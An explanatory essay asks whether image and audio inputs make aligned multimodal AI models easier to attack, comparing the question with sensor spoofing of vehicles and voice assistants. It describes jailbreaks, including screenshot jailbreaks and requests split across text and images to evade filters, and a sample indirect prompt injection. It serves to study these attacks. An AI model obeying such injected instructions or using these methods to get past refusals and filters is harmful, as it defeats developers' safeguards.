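# Does each added input modality make aligned AI models easier to attack? What sensor spoofing and voice-assistant attacks predict

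## What counts as a wider attack surface?

A multimodal AI model is a language model that accepts kinds of input (modalities) besides text, usually still images and increasingly sound and video. An aligned model is one trained to follow its developers' intentions, which includes refusing harmful requests. Attackers look for inputs that defeat this training. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, warned that multimodal models "expand the risk surface" compared with text-only ones. Security engineers had already met a similar problem as cars gained cameras, radar, satellite positioning and LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) and homes gained speakers with always-on microphones. Researchers learned to feed these sensors false signals.

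NIST, the US standards institute, defines a system's attack surface as the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. By that definition, adding a microphone widens the surface. *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, by Howard, Pincus and Wing, turned the idea into a measurement by counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs. But a count of openings leaves out how much effort each one takes and how much damage it allows. A new modality therefore widens the surface by definition, but whether it makes the model easier to attack is a harder question.

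### How a picture reaches a language model

A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table that holds a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token in the vocabulary. The sequence of vectors then passes through a stack of layers, which update each vector with information from others, and the model uses the output of the last layer to predict the next token.

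To add sight or hearing, most developers follow a blueprint that Harwath, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder-Free Multimodal LLMs Learn Implicit Encoders*, set out. An encoder, which its makers have trained separately on images or sound, turns the input into vectors. A small connector reshapes those vectors to fit the language model's own format. If E is the encoder, P the connector and T the lookup table for text, then a picture v with a typed question t enters the language model as one sequence:

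[ P(E(v)), T(t) ]

Models take in sound and video the same way. *OmniDrop* (2026) describes models that split a clip into chunks of, for example, two seconds and place each chunk's video and audio vectors next to each other, so that the sequence stays in time order. According to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), non-text input makes up over 80% of the sequence in most reasoning tasks.

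A few recent models have no separate encoder. Google's Gemma-4 12B cuts pictures into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and sound into windows of 40 milliseconds, then uses a single linear transformation to turn each piece into a vector of 3,840 numbers. Harwath and colleagues found that the model's early layers do the encoder's job instead. Through the first 12 of its 48 layers, the internal representation of a sound or picture stayed nearly the same whatever text or image accompanied it, and the modalities mixed only in later layers. In Inkling-Small, another encoder-free model, the representations stayed mostly stable much deeper into the network.

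Two features of this design matter for security. First, the same language model reads every input, and only training can teach it to give an instruction inside a picture less weight than a typed one. Second, a picture can produce vectors that match no entry in the finite table from which all text vectors come. An older design, the cascaded system, avoids the second feature by converting speech or images to text and passing on only the text.

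### Where refusal comes from

A freshly pretrained model has learned to predict the next word and has no particular tendency to refuse. Developers add that tendency afterwards, starting with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on example prompts and the answers they want, including harmful prompts paired with refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues in which about 5% of such pairs in the training mix was often enough to get safe answers to some 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People rank several answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model trains towards answers that rank well. *RISA* (2026) also lists a later variant in which a model criticises and revises its own answers and then trains on the revisions.

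*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI changed the target of this training with GPT-5. Earlier models learned to comply or refuse based on the apparent intent of the request, so a user could get past the refusal by hiding that intent. The newer method scores the answer instead. Its reward is r = h × s, where h is the answer's helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1, so a severe violation (s = 0) gets no reward however helpful it is. This reward does not depend on the request's modality. But the model is still trained on a particular set of prompts, and what it learns may not carry over to inputs unlike them.

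Those prompts have mostly been text because unsafe multimodal examples are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences, according to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026). Multimodal models therefore tend to inherit their refusals from the language model inside them and get little safety training of their own. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) adds that safety training helps most in the modality it used and much less in others. This probably describes open research models better than the largest commercial ones. OpenAI used additional safety training data before releasing GPT-4V, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests on disallowed requests that combine text and images.

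### Jailbreaks, injections, adversarial examples and spoofing

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an aligned model to produce what it was trained to refuse. For example, a developer might train a reading assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A user could jailbreak it by asking for a ballad about the butler's last night at the manor and getting a final verse that names the murderer.

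In a *prompt injection*, the instruction sits in material that the model reads on somebody's behalf. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page whose author has added a line telling any AI reader to finish with a joke about penguins, and the model does so. OpenAI's card calls this an "indirect" prompt injection. It also counts a "direct" kind, where the user tries to override the developer's instructions. The comparison with sensors concerns the indirect kind, where the instruction comes from neither the user nor the developer.

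An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, to make a model misread it in a way that suits them. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a tabby cat a toaster, though everyone who looks at it still sees a cat. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives the standard notation, in which the attacker replaces an input x with x + δ and keeps the size of δ below a small limit ε. The best-known cases come from driving. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions altered stop signs that vision systems mistook for speed limit signs.

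*Sensor spoofing* feeds a sensor a false physical signal. For example, if someone holds a mug of hot tea under a thermostat, the heating turns off even though the room is cold. The thermostat's software works correctly, but the reading it receives doesn't describe the room. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists serious cases, such as a vehicle that misjudges a distance or misses an obstacle, and a civilian drone that an attacker hijacked with false satellite positioning signals.

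These terms overlap because "jailbreak" refers to a result and "adversarial example" refers to how an input is made, so a subtly altered image can be used to jailbreak a model. Spoofing and jailbreaking differ in four ways that matter when predicting one from the other.

| | Sensor spoofing | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Usually a bystander | Usually the user |
| Goal | A false belief about the world | A forbidden output |
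| Route | A physical signal, such as light, sound or radio | Typed text or an uploaded file |
| Test of success | What the vehicle or device does | A judge's verdict on the answer |

Who the attacker is matters most. A user can upload an exact file, read the reply and try again, while a bystander may get one chance as a car drives past. The budget ε also matters less when the attacker is the user. It is meant to keep changes too small to notice, but someone uploading their own picture only has to get it past the provider's filters. Prompt injection falls between the two columns because the attacker is an outsider, as in spoofing, but works by giving instructions. The result may be an unwanted action instead of a forbidden answer.

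Attack success is also much easier to judge for a car, which either brakes or does not, than for a jailbreak, where it depends on how replies are scored. D'Incà and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it matches one of a set of stock phrases, such as an apology. OpenAI scores whether a reply could meaningfully help with the harmful request, and in its tests with repeated attacks the model passes only if it resists every attempt. An attack success rate from one of these procedures is a poor guide to the rate the other would give.

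### Three ways a modality might matter

When researchers say that images or audio widen the attack surface, they can mean at least three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

A picture can carry words that the user could have typed. For the reading assistant, that would be a photograph of a handwritten note asking who the murderer is. OpenAI tested this on GPT-4V by turning a set of known text jailbreaks into screenshots, and separately by replacing words in its text-only safety tests with pictures that stood for them. It was concerned that filters that search for suspicious text cannot search a picture. On screenshots of a set of requests that the model should refuse, the launch version combined with an added refusal system met OpenAI's target of 100% refusals. If the picture adds nothing beyond its message, a system that reads the words and treats them as typed text should close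 most of the safety gap between pictures and typed text.

A picture can also give finer control over the model's internal state, by moving its internal vectors to places that typed text seldom or never reaches. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the internal states of four open models when 972 unsafe requests arrived either as text or as text with an image. The models refused less often when the requests included images. The researchers located a boundary in the internal state beyond which the models tend to refuse. Unsafe text landed on the refusing side, while most of the equivalent requests with images landed on the other. The refusal mechanism was intact, since directly pushing the internal state to the refusing side made the models refuse even harmless requests.

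D'Incà and colleagues' results only partly fit this. They computed a "refusal direction", the average internal state for refused text requests minus the average for accepted ones. In the model Gemma 3, the internal states for both safe and unsafe pictures leaned towards refusal, whereas Zhang and colleagues had seen the states for unsafe requests move away from it. The two groups mostly used different models and measured in different ways, so the disagreement may be superficial. Both found that a picture shifts the internal state for reasons unrelated to how harmful it is. When D'Incà and colleagues subtracted the average effect of randomly coloured images, safe and unsafe pictures separated much better.

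Neither experiment shows that an attacker can control the direction of the shift. Work on adversarial images provides more relevant evidence. For example, in a 2023 result by Qi and colleagues, cited in Jain and colleagues' survey, a single altered image could serve as a jailbreak for many different requests. How many bits of control each channel offers is a separate question. A cascaded system should remove most of this control because its language model never receives the image's vectors.

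A user can split a request between text and an image so that filters checking each one separately miss it. If the user types "who did it?" and attaches a photograph of the novel's cover, a text filter finds an innocent question and an image filter finds a book, but together they are a request for the ending. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general case, in which harmless text becomes an unsafe request when the model reads it with an image. The obvious remedy is a filter that checks both together. OpenAI uses one for its ChatGPT image generator, where a monitor trained to reason about a prompt's intent checks all text and image input as well as the finished picture.

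A joint filter may not be enough, since the model that answers receives both halves of the request and still often fails to treat the combination as unsafe. Attackers can split a request without using a second modality. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra describes test conversations in which the harmful intent is clear only from the whole exchange. Images give attackers another place to put part of a request, but whether they work better than an earlier message would need to be tested.

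One attack can work in more than one of these ways. A screenshot of a sentence carries the same message as the typed sentence and also shifts the model's internal state, which may be why models that refuse the typed version sometimes answer the screenshot. Most of the evidence concerns images or video, which appear in 58 of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate. Only 9 involve audio.

### When a new route adds no risk

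Suppose an attacker wants one particular output and can get it through text at cost c(text), counted in hours, money or failed attempts. A sensible attacker takes the cheapest route, so adding images changes the cost from c(text) to

min( c(text), c(image) )

If a text jailbreak already works within minutes, an image jailbreak that takes a day of computation adds to the list of known attacks but doesn't change the minimum effort an attacker needs. Adding a route can never raise that minimum, and it lowers it only if the new route is easier than all the existing ones.

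Whether a new input widens the attack surface depends on who is attacking. A chatbot's user can already attack through the text box, so image input gives them one more option. A passer-by who wants to mislead a delivery robot can't type to it, so its camera or microphone may be the only means of attack. Because the same sensor can matter much more to one attacker than to another, a model's attack surface is hard to describe with a single figure.

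The minimum also changes as developers fix weaknesses. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of its automated indirect prompt injections and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%, so the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it was. If typed attacks become that much harder and attacks through pictures or sound do not, a route that didn't widen the attack surface last year could become the easiest one, even if no one has found a better way to use it.

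The questions are whether an added modality makes the easiest attack on an aligned model easier, for which attackers, and how well earlier attacks on vehicle sensors and voice assistants predict the answer. Those attacks are useful evidence to the extent that the same factors determine how difficult both kinds of system are to attack: how much control a channel gives the attacker, what the physical world prevents, and whether one input can reveal that another is false. They may be a poorer guide to models that both take in and produce every modality, because the older systems offer no close precedent.

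## What did attacks on vehicle sensors show?

Automated vehicles, like multimodal models, take in several kinds of input at once and act on the result. Researchers have been attacking those inputs for about a decade. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review common in computer security), Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) analysed 121 papers published between 2015 and 2025 on self-driving cars, ground robots and drones. They excluded vehicles driven by a single neural network or a foundation model, which are the designs closest to a multimodal language model. Their conclusions therefore apply to systems made of separate modules.

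### Five sensors and their false readings

Vehicles carry several sensors because each makes up for weaknesses in the others. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) explains that a camera captures colour and texture but estimates depth poorly, while LiDAR measures depth accurately but records no colour. Researchers have produced false readings in all five kinds of sensor that Zhang and colleagues reviewed.

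| Sensor | What it measures | False readings | Main difficulties for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Light from the scene, as a grid of pixels | Stickers hide an object or change what it seems to be; projected images add objects; lasers change the apparent colour of a traffic light | The view and the lighting change as the vehicle moves |
| LiDAR | Distance, from the time a laser pulse takes to return | Phantom objects, missing objects, a wrong estimate of the vehicle's own location | Angle, distance and the protections in newer units |
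| Radar | Distance, speed and direction of objects, from reflected radio waves | Phantom, missing or displaced objects | The false signal weakens with distance |
| Satellite positioning | The vehicle's position, from the timing of satellite signals | A position that drifts away from the true one | Control only to within metres; other sensors limit the effect |
| Inertial sensors | Acceleration and rotation | Movement that is not happening, caused by sound or electromagnetic interference | Short range, precise alignment, background noise |

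Each of these attacks depends on the physics of one sensor. Laser pulses that put a phantom car in a LiDAR scan don't affect a satellite receiver, so attackers and defenders each had a new problem to research whenever engineers added a sensor to vehicles.

However, an attack on one sensor can also affect another. Sound that disturbs an inertial sensor can also upset a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture. Some vehicles use satellite positioning to correct their LiDAR scans for the vehicle's own movement, and one group distorted the scans with false satellite signals. Zhang and colleagues doubt that this attack is practical, because the attacker would need to know what the victim's LiDAR was recording at the time.

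### LiDAR from 2015 to 2026

LiDAR shows how attacks and defences developed in response to each other. For each pulse it fires, a LiDAR unit calculates the distance as

d = c × Δt / 2

where c is the speed of light and Δt is the time between firing and return. Repeating this in many directions gives a "point cloud", a three-dimensional map made of dots. If an attacker's pulse arrives in place of the real reflection, the dot appears in the wrong place. Timing is critical, since an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a dot by 1.5 metres.

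In 2015 Petit and colleagues recorded a LiDAR's own pulses and sent them back from about a metre away. They created at least 200 false points, but could only make them appear farther away than their own device. In 2017 Shin and colleagues predicted when the LiDAR would fire next, which let them place points closer to the vehicle, though only about ten. They also suggested defences, including pulses with random directions and waveforms, according to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020).

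Driving software uses neural networks to find objects in the point cloud, and false points placed without regard to the network usually failed to fool it. In 2019 Cao and colleagues calculated which false points would work best, which required full access to the network. With 60 points, they made Baidu's Apollo 2.5 driving software report a car just ahead in about 75% of attempts, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000 points.

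Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, tested whether that attack would transfer. They prepared 20 sets of points that fooled a newer version of Apollo, but none of them fooled either of two other detectors. They also found that the attack had needed so few points because detectors learn to recognise partly hidden cars, which return few points. None of the three detectors checked whether anything was blocking the view. An attack based on this weakness required no knowledge of the detector and succeeded about 80% of the time on all three.

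The same finding led to a defence. Software that checks whether something could be blocking the view reduced the attack's success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector reduced it to 2.3%. Sun and colleagues obtained these rates by adding false points to recorded scans, so they are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on the road. The 2019 attack looked specific to one product until someone found the weakness that all three detectors shared, which shows that a failure to transfer can be temporary.

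Manufacturers had meanwhile begun to sell LiDARs with two features that make pulses harder for attackers to imitate. Randomised timing varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will leave. Pulse fingerprinting gives the outgoing light a pattern, and the unit rejects returns that lack it. Manufacturers added these features mainly to stop nearby LiDARs from interfering with each other.

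Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine LiDARs, while each earlier study had used only one. With a better attack device, they put more than 6,000 false points into the scans of an older unit, the VLP-16, enough to draw a convincing car without exploiting any weakness in the neural network. But of the seven units on which they measured false points, the VLP-16 was the only one where they could choose the shape, and nearly all the earlier work had used that unit. On the newer units, randomised timing or fingerprinting prevented them from choosing the shape. They could still add false points at random, from 28 on one newer unit to more than 19,000 on another, so a newer unit doesn't guarantee much protection.

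Hiding an object from a LiDAR takes less precision than faking one, because the attacker only has to turn part of the scan into noise. Sato and colleagues found a jamming attack that does this without the attacker having to know when the LiDAR will fire. It could erase the points in an area large enough for five cars. Randomising the LiDAR's timing did not stop the attack, but fingerprinting made it much less effective.

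Until 2025 nobody had shown these attacks on a vehicle at normal driving speed. In earlier tests the target stood still or moved at 5 km/h or less, and the attacker was at most 15 metres away. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, NDSS 2025) reports attacks on a car travelling at up to 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away. On a LiDAR unit with randomised timing, the attack hid a pedestrian from the detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, about its braking distance at 60 km/h. In another test, a vehicle driven by the open-source Autoware software crashed into a mock car when attacked.

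The results against a fingerprinted unit are harder to interpret. At 60 km/h, a modified attack always worked beyond 40 metres, but its success rate fell to 50% between 20 and 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector missed the pedestrian 51% of the time at that distance, so the 50% success rate is consistent with the attack having no effect there.

As of 2026, how well a LiDAR resists attack depends largely on the attacker's goal. Newer units mostly prevent attackers from creating an object of a chosen shape. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) describes an attack that makes a vehicle misjudge its own location, but notes that the attack relies on a known scan pattern and may work less well on units with randomised timing or fingerprints. But none of the manufacturers' existing measures is enough to stop jamming, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (Yoshida,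 Sato and colleagues, 2026).

Yoshida and colleagues also offer a promising defence. An attacker's light reaches several of the LiDAR's receivers at once and looks the same in each, while real reflections differ because they come from different objects. This difference exists in the raw signal, which LiDARs normally discard after calculating the point cloud. They trained a neural network to separate the two kinds of light and tested it on a LiDAR they had developed with a major supplier. In stationary tests, they recovered 92% of the vehicles that jamming had hidden, compared with 73% in driving tests.

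*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) examines malware on the LiDAR itself. It points out that spoofing from outside requires precise aiming, tight timing and continuous interaction, which are hard to keep up against a moving vehicle. The 2025 road test showed that a well-equipped team can manage it on a straight, flat road, but it is still far beyond what a casual attacker could do.

### From a false reading to a wrong move

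A false reading does no harm unless the vehicle acts on it. Zhang and colleagues traced published attacks through the vehicle's software and wrote down the conditions that an error must meet at each stage. For example, suppose an attacker uses laser pulses to create a phantom car:

1. The detector has to classify the false points as a vehicle.
2. The phantom has to survive sensor fusion, where the software combines LiDAR with other sensors such as cameras.
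3. The tracker, which links detections from one moment to the next, has to keep the phantom instead of dismissing it as a glitch.
4. The planner has to judge that the phantom is close enough to require braking.

The attack fails if any one of these steps fails. A researcher who tests only the detector has tested the first step.

Zhang and colleagues found that four properties of an attack often decide whether it succeeds. The first is precision, or how closely the attacker can control the error. Weather, lighting and sensor noise change what the sensor records, and an outsider rarely knows exactly which hardware and software the vehicle uses. Many published attacks assume full knowledge of the system, and versions that don't are usually weaker.

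Trackers tolerate brief mistakes, so an attacker who wants to hide a car has to keep it hidden frame after frame. In one study of attacks on trajectory prediction (forecasting how other road users will move), sustaining an error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

A vehicle usually has to brake hard only for a nearby object, but nearby objects are the hardest to fake or hide because they return more laser points and fill more of the camera's picture. In one test of physical objects that hide things from LiDAR, the attack worked at distances down to 5 metres on some units, but became less effective as the object got closer.

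Finally, some errors, such as a misread sign, a delayed detection or a wrong forecast of another car's path, cause trouble only in certain road layouts and traffic conditions. A phantom obstacle ahead, by contrast, makes a vehicle stop almost anywhere.

Test systems also tend to be simpler than real ones. Researchers often connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a stand-in for a vehicle. Several studies attacked a neural predictor that Baidu's Apollo software uses only when an object is close and the road lacks clear lane markings. Apollo may make no prediction for an object that is hardly moving, so an attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out could work in the laboratory but have no effect on Apollo.

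These findings are expert judgements about other people's experiments. Two specialists rated each attack on coarse scales such as low, medium and high. Fifteen researchers reviewed the ratings of attacks they had published or knew well, which covered 13 of the 38 categories. At least 90% of them judged each aspect correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of the treatment of uncertainty.

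Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) give direct evidence of the same gap in an earlier review, *SoK*. They examined 53 papers on the AI components of self-driving vehicles, then simulated attacks on stop-sign detection in 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting. The results for the detector often contradicted those for the whole vehicle. They also describe a mistake in the opposite direction. A 2017 paper concluded that adversarial examples were not a concern for object detectors in autonomous vehicles, but within about a year two other groups had demonstrated such attacks in the physical world.

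### Traffic signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, compared laboratory results with results from commercially available cars. They borrowed or rented four unnamed 2023 and 2024 models from popular US brands. Each car had a camera that reads traffic signs and a display that shows them to the driver. Two cars recognised STOP signs and three recognised speed limits, including one that did both, so there were five functions to attack.

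The researchers chose three published methods for hiding a sign with printed stickers, by Eykholt and colleagues (2018), Zhao and colleagues (2019) and Jia and colleagues (2022). The stickers disrupt recognition, unlike written signs that give a multimodal model instructions. The cars' software was secret, so the team designed the stickers to fool public detectors, two for each method, and then tested whether they also fooled the cars. This gave 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, and the team drove past the sign three times for each.

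Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two worked every time.

| Method | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

The method with the best laboratory result did worst on the cars, even though its inventors had previously used it successfully on an unnamed commercial vehicle. The two sticker designs that worked did so only against the STOP-sign function of one model, and neither affected that car's reading of speed limits. Their success rate against this function was 100%, far higher than their inventors had reported for transfer between research models. The 6.67% average therefore doesn't describe any of the cars, because the risk from these stickers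 looked close to zero for most of them, while one popular model had a serious weakness.

The two averages are also not quite comparable. The original papers mostly counted success frame by frame, while Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three methods because none of the inventors had released their code, but the rebuilt versions performed about as well as the originals or better in the laboratory. Three runs per combination, all in afternoon sunshine, can't rule out an attack that works occasionally.

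Wang and colleagues estimate that their results represent at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. This is probably too high, because it counts all the cars sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four brands.

### Why remembering a sign matters

While looking for an explanation, the researchers found that some of the cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They parked a car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, removed the sign and waited up to a minute before driving past the spot. Three of the four models still responded as if the sign were there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its location.

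Such a memory makes hiding a sign much harder. Suppose a car has ten separate moments at which it could read a sign, and a sticker hides the sign with a probability of 90% at each. If the moments are independent, the chance of hiding the sign at all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

The car remembers a sign after reading it correctly once, so an attack with a 90% chance of working at any given moment fails on about two out of three approaches.

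For a false sign the effect is reversed. If a fake has only a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment, the chance that it succeeds at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

and the car then remembers a sign that was never there. The same memory protects against one attack and helps the other.

The car sees the same sticker in much the same light throughout its approach, so the outcomes at different moments are not independent. If every moment had the same outcome, the chances would stay at 90% and 10%. The true figures probably lie between these and the figures for independent moments.

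Wang and colleagues used the same reasoning to recalculate success rates for the published attacks. They measured how often each attack worked at different distances and multiplied the probabilities, using a range of normal driving speeds and assumptions about how quickly a car memorises a sign. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for Eykholt and colleagues' hiding attack and from 87.1% to 45.1% for Zhao and colleagues'. Zhao and colleagues' attack for making false signs appear worked only about a third as often per frame as their hiding attack, but the recalculation raised its success rate to 87.6%.

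Sign memory doesn't explain all the results on the cars. The one model without it resisted all six combinations, and the model that the stickers fooled did remember STOP signs. Differences between the secret detectors and the public ones must explain at least some of the results, but the researchers could not inspect the software to check.

The tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a real road. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at that speed, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph, so it has many more chances to read the sign. The team tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so we don't know how well false signs, which they calculated to be the greater danger, would work on these models.

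### Two lessons

Researchers found attacks specific to each of the five kinds of sensor, and protecting one kind did little for the others. Images, sound and video will probably each bring their own attacks to multimodal models too. This doesn't mean each will make the model easier to attack, since many of the vehicle attacks were difficult, expensive or limited to certain hardware.

The second is that laboratory results overstated the effect on deployed systems, sometimes by a large factor. Researchers risk the same mistake if they test a jailbreak on an open model and assume it will work on a commercial product. But part of the gap for vehicles came from obstacles that a chatbot user doesn't face, such as distance, lighting and the need to keep an attack going while the target moves. A chatbot user also needs to succeed only once, which makes a jailbreak more like planting a false sign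 than hiding a real one.

The gap between laboratory demonstrations and practical attacks can also close, though for LiDAR spoofing this took about ten years. In 2015, spoofing worked at a range of one metre. By 2025, it worked at 110 metres and against a car moving at 60 km/h.

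## What did attacks on voice assistants show?

Voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa are a closer precedent for multimodal models than cars are, because an attacker who reaches one can give it commands. Most of the research was on cascaded systems, in which recognition software transcribed the spoken command and another program carried it out. The assistant stayed idle until it detected a wake word, such as "Alexa".

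Researchers found weaknesses in voice assistants' microphones and recognition software. The microphones responded to signals that people can't hear, and the software detected words in sounds that people took for noise or music. An AI model that receives audio through a phone still depends on the phone's microphone but may not use the old recognition software, so the two weaknesses may not carry over equally.

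### Commands that nobody can hear

People can't hear sounds above about 20 kHz, and phones contain filters that remove them. *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used ultrasound to get spoken commands past these filters. A microphone's output isn't exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it, and this distortion recreated the command at normal speech frequencies before the signal reached the filter.

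The team tested 7 recognition systems on 16 types of device, including phones, a smart speaker and a car, and succeeded on nearly all of them. An attempt counted only if the system recognised every word correctly. The maximum range varied from 2 to 175 centimetres and depended heavily on the hardware. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from up to 175 centimetres away, but an iPhone 6s running the same assistant accepted them only from up to 4 centimetres. Background noise also reduced the success rate. A short command to an Apple Watch worked every time at office noise levels but only 30% of the time at street noise levels.

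Attackers can't extend the range just by turning up the volume, because their loudspeaker also distorts the sound and makes the hidden command audible. *Light Commands* (Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that Roy and colleagues reached about 7.6 metres in 2018 before the command became audible. The paper's own attack used laser light and worked from much further away.

Microphones respond to changes in the brightness of a laser beam as if they were sound. Sugawara and colleagues tested 17 popular devices, and all of them accepted commands sent this way. Two smart speakers still responded at 110 metres, the length of the longest corridor the team could use. In another test, a command reached a speaker 75 metres away in a different building, through a closed double-glazed window. Phones and tablets were harder to attack, with ranges of 5 to 20 metres.

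An attack with light needs a clear line of sight, and the attacker has to aim at the microphone's opening, which is difficult if the target is a phone in someone's hand. The attack can also fail abruptly as distance increases. One fabric-covered speaker accepted 39 of 40 commands at 20 metres and none at 27.

The laser attack needed no adjustment for individual devices, and it worked on assistants from four companies. The weakness was in the microphones, so it didn't matter much whose software the device ran.

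### Sounds that only the software understands

Speech recognition software cuts a recording into slices of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each slice to a few numbers, called features, that describe the sounds important to speech. A neural network then estimates which letters each slice might contain, and a decoder searches for the most likely sentence. Attackers have exploited both the features and the network.

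Calculating the features discards information, so two recordings can sound very different to a person but give the software nearly the same numbers. *Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini and colleagues, 2016) used this to produce commands that people heard as noise. One version worked through the air from half a metre away, without knowledge of the target's internal design. But people could still hear the noise, as Zhang and colleagues pointed out when they introduced their silent method.

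*CommanderSong* (2018) exploited the neural network instead, altering songs so that Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, transcribed them as commands. Making the songs required full access to Kaldi. They worked about 80% of the time when played aloud and every time when supplied as files. Also in 2018, Carlini and Wagner made DeepSpeech, another open-source recogniser, transcribe recordings as sentences of their choice, but this worked only when the recordings were supplied as files.

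Nobody outside Apple or Amazon has that kind of access to Siri or Alexa, so an attacker would have to design the recording to fool a public speech recogniser and hope that it also worked on Siri or Alexa.

### Did altered recordings transfer?

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, reviewed the field and tested this directly. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech, an automatic speech recognition (ASR) system, varying only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They then chose 98 recordings that all the copies transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's method to alter them so that one copy would produce one of 11 target phrases. This gave 17,243 altered recordings.

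None of the recordings produced the target phrase on any other copy of the model, and the phrase didn't appear among the ten most likely transcriptions. The result was the same when the team trained copies with identical seeds. The researchers attribute this to tiny differences in how graphics processors carry out the calculations, which can give two models different decision boundaries even when everything else matches. A second attack method, with roughly 240,000 recordings, also failed completely.

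To find out whether transfer was possible at all, they made the task much easier. They replaced the unrelated target command with a sentence that the model already rated as likely for that recording, such as the original sentence with a few words swapped for similar-sounding ones.

| Target sentence | Transfer with slight alterations | Transfer with stronger alterations |
|---|---|---|
| The model's second choice | 6.5% | 40% |
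| The model's third choice | 3.0% | 31% |
| An unrelated command | 0% | 0% |

Altered images, by contrast, often transfer between quite different models. Abdullah and colleagues give several reasons why audio might be harder. Image classifiers usually work directly on pixels, whereas speech passes through hand-designed processing first. Many recognisers also carry information forward from one moment to the next, so an alteration has to work across the whole recording at once. And the output is a sentence instead of a single label. Suppose a command has five words and each has a 60% chance of surviving the move to a new model. If the words are independent, the whole command survives with a probability of

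0.6⁵ ≈ 8%

The attacks that failed to transfer used the network's gradients, which show how each small change to the input affects the output. Attacks on the features transferred well because most recognisers calculate similar features. One such attack, which Abdullah had helped develop earlier, worked on 12 systems.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) disputed the conclusion in *SoK: A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They suspected that the failed recordings had been fitted too closely to one model, so they made the alterations more robust and tried again. Five of their ten phrases transferred from DeepSpeech to Microsoft's commercial service. For one of these phrases, 87 of 92 recordings worked on Microsoft's service but none worked on the next version of DeepSpeech, which is hard to explain if transfer depends on similarity between models.

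Chen and colleagues used a looser test, counting an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in Microsoft's five most likely transcriptions or DeepSpeech's ten. The looser test can't explain the whole disagreement, because Abdullah and colleagues had also checked the top ten and found nothing. A bigger problem is that the recordings for each phrase were successive versions of one altered song clip, so the 92 recordings are much weaker evidence than 92 separate attempts would be.

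Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provide the strongest evidence against the 2020 conclusion in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They made recordings that fooled four public recognisers of different designs, then tried them on systems they had never queried. All ten commands worked on Siri, Alexa and four online transcription services. A transcription counted as a success only if it matched the command exactly.

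The 100% figure comes from a lenient criterion, which counted a command as a success if any one of its recordings worked. On Siri and Alexa, the team played ten recordings for each command, up to three times each, from a loudspeaker about 10 centimetres away in a quiet office. On average, 6.6 of the ten worked, so luck doesn't explain the result. People could also hear the recordings. When 38 volunteers listened through a laptop's speakers, they called them noisy 72% of the time and normal 13% of the time, but could make out fewer than 4% of the commands.

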